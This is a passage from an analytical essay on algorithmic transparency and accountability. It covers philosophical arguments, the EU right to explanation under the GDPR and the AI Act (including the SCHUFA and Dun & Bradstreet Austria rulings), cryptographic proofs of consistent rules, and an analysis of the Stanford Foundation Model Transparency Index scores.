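A justification may also be sound without describing how the decision was made. An office could refuse a claim by tossing a coin, then find a good reason in the file. Lazar argues that justifications alone do not satisfy the publicity requirement, because citizens need to know how the powerful reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it. Binns's account of public reason is probably better read as a test to apply to an honest explanation than as a replacement for one.

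### Whether software should face stricter demands than officials

All three arguments could apply to a human official with a paper file. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A judge explains a sentence by giving ordinary reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence. Nobody asks what happened in her brain, and her stated reasons may not be what led to her decision. On this view, software should have to give about the same kind of reasons, and critics should not insist on seeing its inner workings.

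The double standard argument, as Hill sets it out in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, claims that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second claim is doubtful even if the first is true, because both could be too opaque. The hidden reasoning of judges, for example, might be a reason to demand more transparency from judges.

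Defenders and critics of a double standard agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. Defenders also argue that engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, and that because engineers chose the design, they bear more responsibility for what the program does.

The defenders cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, as one example. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading, the system pushed the plane's nose down. In ordinary language, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. A pilot might give a reason of that kind, but to prevent another crash, investigators had to know that the design depended on one sensor. The defenders add that some models may have no such ordinary reasons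 to report. An image classifier, for example, might depend on a combination of pixel values that corresponds to no human concept.

Lazar thinks the comparison with human minds is misplaced. An institution can explain an official's decision without knowing her private motives, by stating what procedure she followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated like cases alike and who authorised her to decide. It can answer the same questions about software. Kroll (2018) similarly argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and can disclose the grounds for that judgement even if nobody can trace each output.

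Scale may also justify stricter demands. American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. One judge can influence bail decisions in her own court, but Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS can influence them in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different measure of fairness.

The case for a double standard is strongest for record-keeping. An official who used an old address file in March may not remember it by June, but a program can easily store the date of every file it uses. The case is weaker for demands that a program reveal deeper reasoning behind its output, because the program may have nothing to reveal that would help a claimant, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that officials rarely provide such reasoning.

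### From disclosure to consequences

Even a perfect explanation may have no effect. Vredenburgh points out that a claimant cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is little use to people who do not know whether they should appeal. Disclosure is several steps short of accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires a forum that can question an actor, judge it and impose consequences.

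Suppose that the benefits office publishes the log of its March run, and that each of the five later steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, whatever happened at the others. The number is invented, and 70 percent is fairly generous. Of 1,000 such disclosures, this many would survive each step:

| Step | In the benefits example | Disclosures left |
|---|---|---|
| The office publishes information | It posts the log online | 1,000 |
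| Someone receives it | A welfare adviser downloads the log | 700 |
| She understands it | She sees that the address file dates from June | 490 |
| She has standing before a forum | She may represent the woman at a tribunal | 343 |
| The forum judges | The tribunal rules that the score was wrong | 240 |
| Consequences follow | The office removes the flag and repairs the file transfer | 168 |

The last figure is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. Making one step certain would raise it only to 24 percent, so a law that perfected only the website would achieve little. If every step succeeded 90 percent of the time, the overall success rate would be 59 percent.

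The steps are unlikely to be independent. A newspaper that takes up a story may read the documents, hire an expert to interpret them and embarrass the minister into acting. Suppose that half of all disclosures attract such attention and pass each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass each step 50 percent of the time. The average chance at a single step is still 70 percent, but now about 31 percent of disclosures lead to consequences. The rate is 59 percent in the half that attracted attention and 3 percent in the other half.

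Several people or organisations may also try to use the same disclosure. If an ombudsman, a charity and a newspaper each had an independent 17 percent chance of getting a result, the chance of at least one succeeding would be just over 42 percent. That chance would be lower if all three depended on the same reluctant tribunal.

Scholars of public administration noticed the weak link between transparency and accountability before algorithms became a common concern. In a review of the field, Albert Meijer concluded that transparency can help make officials accountable where there are "actors capable of processing the information". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a consensus. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency,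 where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. It adds that transparency is meaningful only if it also connects to actions people can take.

### Whether a critical audience is necessary

*Transparent to whom*, by Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman, makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can be held accountable without a critical audience. It draws partly on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight cases of models in government and industry.

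One of its examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The developers made it open-source so that anyone could examine it. They noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, but felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. If they were right, openness made the model more credible although few people had checked it. This is the developers' impression, and they had no closed version of the model for comparison, so it shows that the effect is plausible but not that it is common.

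An expert audience may not be critical either. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government pensions model. The Office was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was a good idea. Reviewers also could not simply rely on the developers, who said they knew some parts of Pensim2 much better than others. One had worked with its spreadsheets but had no idea how colleagues had derived some of the numbers.

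Courts, auditors and journalists can examine a system on the public's behalf, which is a good reason not to judge a disclosure by how many citizens read it. This is consistent with Kemper and Kolkman's claim that accountability requires a critical audience, since an auditor who reads the documents carefully is such an audience.

The objection does show that the skill, the interest and the standing need not all belong to one body. De Troya and colleagues describe how Dutch city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, whose investigations the city must cooperate with. Campaign groups lack this legal power, but one with a good analyst can do research and pass it to an ombudsman, and together they may achieve what neither could alone.

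People subject to a system can sometimes form their own audience. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, workers originally had no way to share information about the people who commissioned the work. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a tool called Turkopticon let workers expose those who treated them badly and helped them act together to get better jobs. Because workers could turn down tasks from someone with a bad reputation, they did not need a tribunal. Benefits claimants do not have that option, so they depend much more on a formal forum.

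Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is more worried about relying on intermediaries. Technical disclosures mean most to AI experts, many of whom work for private companies, and she argues that they give these experts unaccountable power to evaluate or obscure a system. She would prefer public bodies to justify whole systems in terms citizens can understand, by standards set through politics. A benefits office, for instance, might have to say how many honest people it wrongly investigates, why it considers that number acceptable and who made that choice. People could argue about this without knowing any statistics, although someone would still have to check the number.

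Another challenge to Kemper and Kolkman is that expected scrutiny can change conduct before anyone looks. Suppose the office could fix its file transfer for 5,000 euros, and a scandal would cost it 100,000. If its managers think publication carries a 17 percent risk of a scandal, the expected loss is 17,000 euros, and they should fix the transfer. Publication can therefore be a deterrent even if it usually leads to no scandal. But if the managers learn that nobody reads the logs and lower their estimate to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 2,000 euros, which is less than the cost of the repair. Deterrence doesn't require someone to be reading the logs on a given day, but it does depend on managers believing that a capable reader might appear.

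Disclosure can improve conduct even without an audience. An office that has to fill in a public form about its software must first find out what software it has, and may discover problems as it does so. de Troya and colleagues cite research that found a "disciplinary effect" of this kind in organisations that keep algorithm registers. Binns similarly expects that operators who have to justify a system will think through its goals and limits in advance. These benefits do not amount to accountability, which still requires a critical audience outside the office to question it and judge its answers.

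### Who chooses the explanation

An audience that is able and willing to act may still see only what the operator wants it to see. In the benefits example, the program flagged the woman for two late reports and one move. The office could tell her either that she would have avoided the flag if she had not moved, or that she would have avoided it with one fewer late report. Both statements are true of the program. The first would alert her to the mistake, because she knows she did not move that year. The second would probably persuade her that she was at fault.

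Computer scientists call statements like these counterfactual explanations and have developed many ways to produce them. Such explanations are popular partly because an operator can give them without revealing its model or data. Pamuk objects that a system usually offers only one or a few of the many that are true, so whoever chooses which ones to give gains power over the people who receive them. She imagines a child protection agency that uses software to tell parents what they must do to get their child back, such as move house or seek mental health treatment. The parents could not ask why that would help, and with so much at stake they would have little choice but to obey.

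An operator can mislead people by giving simplified or mistaken explanations, as well as by choosing which true statements to disclose. Vredenburgh acknowledges that simplified accounts of complex models can create an illusion of understanding and give decision-makers more room to act unfairly. Kroll warns that explanations may be "just-so" stories that lend credibility to a mistaken account. Vredenburgh's main safeguard is free experts, but they would help only if they could see more than the explanation the operator had prepared.

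This is a serious objection to treating an operator's explanation as final, but not to explanations in general. Human officials also choose what to put in a letter, so courts let the other side ask questions and demand documents. The woman's adviser needs the same powers. If the adviser can ask for the date of every file behind the score, the office's choice of explanation matters much less.

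## Legal research on what must be disclosed

The law determines whether an adviser can demand the date of every file behind a score. Legal scholars read statutes and judgments to find out who must disclose what to whom, when, and with what exceptions. The texts are often ambiguous, so scholars also argue about how judges should read them. A high court can make one reading binding, even if most scholars preferred another.

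The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interprets a rule by its wording, context and purpose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scores, it had to decide what "meaningful information" meant. EU law is equally valid in every official language, but the versions of this phrase differ. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian text a word for relevant, and the Spanish text a word that emphasises importance. The English word "meaningful" can refer either to how easily people understand the information or to its value. The court treated these meanings as complementary instead of choosing one.

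### The dispute over a right to explanation

That judgment largely settled a dispute about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and took effect in 2018. Article 22 bars organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

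That list does not include an explanation, which appears only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the preamble, and they help judges interpret a law but do not normally create rights by themselves. However, Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, both on their own initiative and on request.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the GDPR contains no such right. Both sides could cite the text. There is a right to an explanation if the recital is legally binding. If only the articles are, the answer depends on whether "logic" means a general description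 of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions, or the reasons for one person's result.

Other scholars doubted that the right to an explanation deserved so much attention. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already called it "probably not the remedy you are looking for" in the title of a 2017 paper. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they asked whether people should have a right to better decisions instead. That question matters whatever the GDPR means, because an office can clearly explain a bad rule.

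### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

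In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU rejected that last argument. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the company that produced it has already made an automated decision.

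The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. A similar gap could arise when an outside firm calculates scores for a benefits office.

The ruling also limits when SCHUFA may produce such scores. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, so SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal in OQ's case, whether an exception covered it, and whether SCHUFA met the other conditions.

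A public body will often rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The CJEU held that such a law must itself contain safeguards, so a provision that merely permits an office to use a benefits score is not enough. The law must require appropriate statistical methods, the correction of inaccuracies and protection against discrimination, and it must at least let people obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision.

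It is unclear how much a decision-maker must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. An office that refuses everyone who scores above 70 clearly does. But if officials read every file and depart from the score in a third of cases, the office could argue that the score is only one piece of evidence. If a court agreed, the claimant would lose her rights under Article 22, even though the score may have influenced every official who saw it. To contest the office's account, she would need to know how often officials depart from the score, and probably only the office has that figure.

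### Why a formula is not an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company refused a woman known as CK a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, but the score suggested that her credit was very good, which could hardly explain the refusal.

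An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had infringed her right to information. She applied to the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, but the city decided that the firm had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. The expert recommended that it provide:

- the personal data that it had used,
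- the mathematical formula,
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the account was accurate.

The CJEU agreed that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it had applied so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used. The judges added that companies have this duty even when their systems are complex.

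However, they did not think a company could satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right to an explanation is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, and a page of algebra usually does not help them do either.

Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22, although Article 22 itself does not list one, as Wachter and her colleagues argued. The judges found the right in Article 15, and relied on the recital and the purpose of Article 22 to interpret the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

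The ruling helps people understand a decision more than it helps them verify the explanation they receive. CK could do little with a formula, but her expert could have used it to recalculate her score. The judges cited guidance that the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation, and it saw clear signs that CK had received one. The CJEU replied that the firm had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her, and that she could check her own data under the ordinary right of access. Someone who receives a false but plausible explanation may never have such an obvious reason to question it.

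### Who weighs trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both cited trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where doing so would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

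This is a considerable improvement, because the company no longer decides whether its own secrecy is justified, and the evidence may go to someone who can test it. But the person affected has to rely on a body that may disagree with her. The data protection commissioner for Hesse, for example, rejected OQ's complaint because it was not established that SCHUFA had broken its obligations. Judges may also need outside help to understand a scoring model, as the Vienna court did. The ruling cannot ensure that those it assigns to examine trade secrets have the necessary skills or staff.

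### Counterfactual explanations

The judges suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to tell someone how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They still maintained that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. They also noted how hard it is to explain the inner workings of a complex system, which a counterfactual explanation does not have to describe.

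If *x* stands for the facts about an applicant and *f* for the lender's rule, the aim is to find the altered facts *x′* that

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = approve,

where *d* is some measure of how far the altered facts are from the real ones.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income, subtracts 3 points for every 1,000 euros of debt, and subtracts another 12 if they live in certain postcodes. It lends to people with 40 points or more. A woman in one of those postcodes earns 35,000 euros and owes 10,000, so she scores 28 and the lender refuses her.

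| What changes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 − 30 − 12 | 28 (refused) |
| Income rises to €41,000 | 82 − 30 − 12 | 40 (approved) |
| Debt falls to €6,000 | 70 − 18 − 12 | 40 (approved) |
| She lives in another postcode | 70 − 30 − 0 | 40 (approved) |

If the lender reports only the smallest change, the result depends on how it measures distance. In euros, the change in debt (4,000) is smaller than the change in income (6,000). But suppose that incomes typically differ between applicants by 12,000 euros and debts by only 2,000. Relative to these differences, the change in income is smaller, because it is half the typical difference in income, while the change in debt is twice the typical difference in debt. A move to another postcode has no natural size in euros, so the lender has to decide how large it is, or whether to consider it at all.

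A lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 6,000 euros. If she had already brought her debt down to that amount by paying off 4,000 euros last month, she can prove that the lender's records are out of date and that the error led to the rejection. Otherwise she has a target, although the lender has not promised to use the same rule next year.

She does not learn that a neighbour with the same income and debt but a different postcode would have got the loan. As Pamuk warned, the lender can choose which counterfactual to give, and it has an obvious reason to mention the debt rather than the postcode. She also does not learn why the lender penalises certain postcodes, or how many other people it has refused for the same reason.

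*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* probably rules out a letter that mentions only the debt, because an applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A letter might instead list income, debt and postcode as the relevant data but give a counterfactual only for debt. The applicant would then know that her postcode mattered, but not that a different postcode would have got her the loan. It is unclear whether such a letter would be enough.

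### The EU AI Act

The GDPR applies to personal data, while the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers AI systems and requires disclosure to users, people affected by decisions, and the public.

Article 50 sets out the duties towards users, which the law firm Reed Smith summarises as covering systems that interact directly with people, systems that generate synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. These rules mainly let people know that AI is involved. A claimant who asks a benefits office's chatbot about her refusal should be told that she is talking to a machine, but Article 50 does not entitle her to any information about her score.

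Article 86 is more relevant to her. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, it entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the fields the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education and access to essential services. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She makes her request to the organisation that used the system, even if another firm built it.

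Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could therefore help a claimant even if an official read her file before refusing her claim. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. *SCHUFA* probably narrowed Article 86's role further by bringing more scores under the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

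In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reason as delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on whether the standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out most of the current dates:

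| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling users about AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking the output of generative systems that were already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed fields | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
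| Requirements for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Requirements for AI in certain large EU IT systems | 31 December 2030 |

The amendment left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, a court might conclude that nobody can use the right it grants before December 2027. The wait could be longer for a system already in use by then. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to the operators of such a system only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If a claimant asked for an explanation under Article 86 in 2029, the benefits office could argue, perhaps correctly, that it did not yet owe her one.

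She could still use the GDPR if her case fell under Article 22, although that law may change too. In July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### The public database and its closed section

The Act also requires organisations to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Under *Article 49*, the provider, usually the firm that develops a system, must register it before putting it on the market, and public authorities must register that they use it. Private companies don't have to register their use, so once the rules apply in full, a journalist should be able to look up whether a city uses a particular benefits system, but not whether a bank uses a particular credit-scoring system.

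Providers must also register a system in one of the listed fields if they have concluded that it is not high-risk. They have an incentive to reach that conclusion, and without registration outsiders might never learn that they had. The 2026 amendment kept the duty and described it as crucial for public accountability, but removed two items from the form. Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted items, which seems to be an oversight by the legislators.

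Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU database, which contains less information and which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that do not apply to these systems, although it predates the 2026 changes. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure nationally instead of in the EU database.

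Police have reasons to hide some details of a system from the people it is meant to catch. Lazar's argument about military targeting suggests that they should still answer to the public's representatives in a secure setting. The closed section gives access to regulators, but not to members of parliament or an asylum seeker's lawyer. Those without access might not even know which system to ask about.

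### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A court that examines a secret rule has to trust that the company has shown it the real one. To address this, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that an organisation use cryptography to prove that it had applied one fixed rule to everyone, without revealing the rule.

It would start with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope on public display. The office takes the text of its rule, *R*, adds a long random number, *r*, and runs both through a function, *H*, that turns any text into a short code:

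*c* = *H*(*R*, *r*)

The office publishes *c* before it makes any decisions. If the function is well designed, nobody can work out the rule from *c*, and the office cannot find a different rule that produces the same *c*. If a judge later orders the office to reveal *R* and *r*, she can recalculate *c* and see whether the office changed the rule.

The office also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a man wants to convince a woman who can't tell red from green that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and he says whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers,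 she is confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

For a claimant with data *x* and result *y*, the office would prove that it knows a rule *R* and a number *r* such that

*H*(*R*, *r*) = *c* and *R*(*x*) = *y*.

Her adviser could check the proof with a program. Every claimant's proof refers to the same published code, so claimants can confirm that the office used the same rule for all of them.

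Suppose the benefits office commits in January to the rule from the earlier example: 2 points for each late report, 1 for each change of address, and a flag at 5. In March an official quietly lowers the cut-off to 4 in one district, and the program there flags a man with two late reports and no changes of address. The office cannot produce a valid proof that it followed the January rule, because that rule would not have flagged him. He can therefore show that something is wrong without seeing the rule.

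The method would not have helped the woman whose address file was out of date. The program applied the rule correctly to the outdated data, so the proof would be valid. She could find the mistake only if the office also told her what data it had used.

The proof also does not show that a rule is just. If the lender in the credit example applied its postcode penalty to everyone in those postcodes, it could prove that it had followed the same rule every time. A lender could also prove that its hidden rule had a certain property, such as not using postcodes. But somebody would first have to decide which properties matter, and the lender might use another fact with almost the same effect, such as the branch where a person applied.

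The proposal is most useful where people suspect favouritism or an undisclosed change of rule. It complements the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since a judge weighing a trade secret could use it to confirm that the company had given her the rule it actually used. A claimant with a valid proof would still need an explanation of why she lost her benefit.

### Rights in law and in practice

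Legal analysis can establish what an organisation must disclose, but not whether it does so. In October 2019, CK obtained a final, enforceable ruling that entitled her to information from the firm. The city refused to enforce it even though the firm had given her no further information, and more than five years passed before the CJEU clarified what the firm had to explain.

CK was also unusually persistent. Her dispute over a contract for 10 euros a month went through a data protection authority, a city council and three courts. Most people would probably give up much earlier, so their cases would never appear in a law report. To find out how often companies answer such requests properly, researchers have to send requests and check the replies.

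## Indices that score how much AI companies disclose

A transparency index scores what companies already publish against a fixed list of indicators, which is quicker than sending them requests and checking the replies. Researchers use similar checklists to study governments' algorithm registers, but the best-known index covers companies that build foundation models. These are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on broad data and adapted to many uses.

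Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and published new editions in May 2024 and December 2025. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest as of early December 2026.

### How the Stanford index works

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe five steps for producing the index in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team chooses 100 indicators, selects companies, gathers information about them, scores it, and lets the companies respond. The 2025 edition took a year.

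The indicators fall into three domains, which follow a model from its raw materials to its use:

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what goes into building the model | 34 | "What is the cost of building the model?" |
| Model: its properties, tests and release | 30 | "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" |
| Downstream: its use and effects | 36 | "Does the developer disclose a whistleblower protection policy?" |

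A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a company would, for example, decide not to release a model. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies, with no credit for partial answers.

The index team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven agreed to write reports on their own disclosures and had at least four weeks to do it. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the share of companies that agreed fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The index team wrote the reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out. It judged every company on one flagship model from the first half of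 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3, and most have released newer models since.

For those six companies, people and an AI agent separately searched the same sources for information. The agent found information the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the people found information it had missed on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its results.

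Researchers who knew exactly what they were looking for missed a surprising amount of public information. In a footnote to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) ask whether public information amounts to transparency if even a systematic, high-effort search does not find it. If transparency depends on what an audience can get and understand, such information adds very little.

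Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4 percent of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because the average score at this stage was about 31, and two people who awarded points at random in 31 percent of cases would agree 57 percent of the time. The scorers' agreement rate was about three quarters of the way from 57 percent to 100 percent, which is good.

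Finally, the companies saw their scores and could object or add information. They did so for an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, with the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gaining 19 points.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

The average final score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
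|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Stanford team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Stanford team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Stanford team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Stanford team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Stanford team |
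| xAI | – | 14 | Stanford team |

The 13 companies average 41, but few score close to that. The top three, which all sell mainly to businesses, average 78, and the other ten average about 30.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they satisfied 15 percent of the indicators on average. They satisfied 25 percent of the indicators on how people use their models, 26 percent on the computing power behind them and 29 percent on their impact. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only two of them released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

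IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues infer that these differences reflect companies' choices more than outside constraints. IBM is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it estimates that its model cost about $10 million, and a company that spends far more on a model it hopes will lead the market has more to lose by describing it. Google, for instance, argued that exact figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. The developers thought to use the most computing power also disclose the least about it.

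### Why the average fell

The fall from 58 to 41 gave Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, its title. But the team scored a different set of companies in 2025. Five developers from the 2024 edition were gone, and four new ones had joined. The published scores are enough to separate the effects:

| Change | Effect on the average |
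|---|---|
| Five developers left (they had averaged about 63) | −2.6 |
| Scores changed at the nine companies in both editions | −6.1 |
| Four companies joined (they averaged 21.5) | −8.5 |
| Total | −17.2 |

So only about a third of the fall took place at companies the team had scored before. Wan and colleagues list six of these companies whose scores dropped, by 93 points in all, and Meta (29) and Mistral (37) account for 66 of those points. The list leaves out AI21 Labs, which lost 9. Without Meta and Mistral, the average of the other seven companies rose slightly, from 54.7 to 56.3.

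The team had also changed all but nine of the 100 indicators. Fifty-five were new, and the rest were adapted from old ones. The team deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same material in both years could therefore lose points. Other indicators became easier to meet. For example, a company had to disclose only its five largest sources of data instead of every source.

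Mistral's score may have fallen for several reasons. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so the fall in its score is harder to attribute to a change in who wrote the report. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship.

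The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Wan and colleagues give several such examples, but they do not report how the average score changed on the nine indicators that stayed the same, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

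The rise from 37 to 58 the year before is hard to interpret for a different reason. The indicators were identical, but the team searched for public information in 2023 and asked companies to write reports in 2024. On average, companies used the reports to publish new information on 16.6 indicators. The reports did give outsiders more information, but companies published it mostly because the team asked them to.

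The same effect complicates comparisons within the 2025 edition. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Writing a report may bring out information that nobody could otherwise have found, or secretive companies may be less willing to write one. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as downloadable code. Companies with their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap. However, two of the six were terms of use and a change log, which every company had. On the remaining four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, so a good part of the overall gap probably reflects how open the companies are.

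Some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. The 17-point drop is a poor estimate of how much less the industry disclosed.

### Whether the score measures transparency

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The close agreement between Stanford's scorers shows that they applied the list consistently, but not that the list measures transparency.

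OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, so they look about equally transparent. Yet the two companies got the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. It follows that OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators that DeepSeek did not, DeepSeek satisfied 22 that OpenAI did not, and only 10 were common to both. The results by subject show how different they are:

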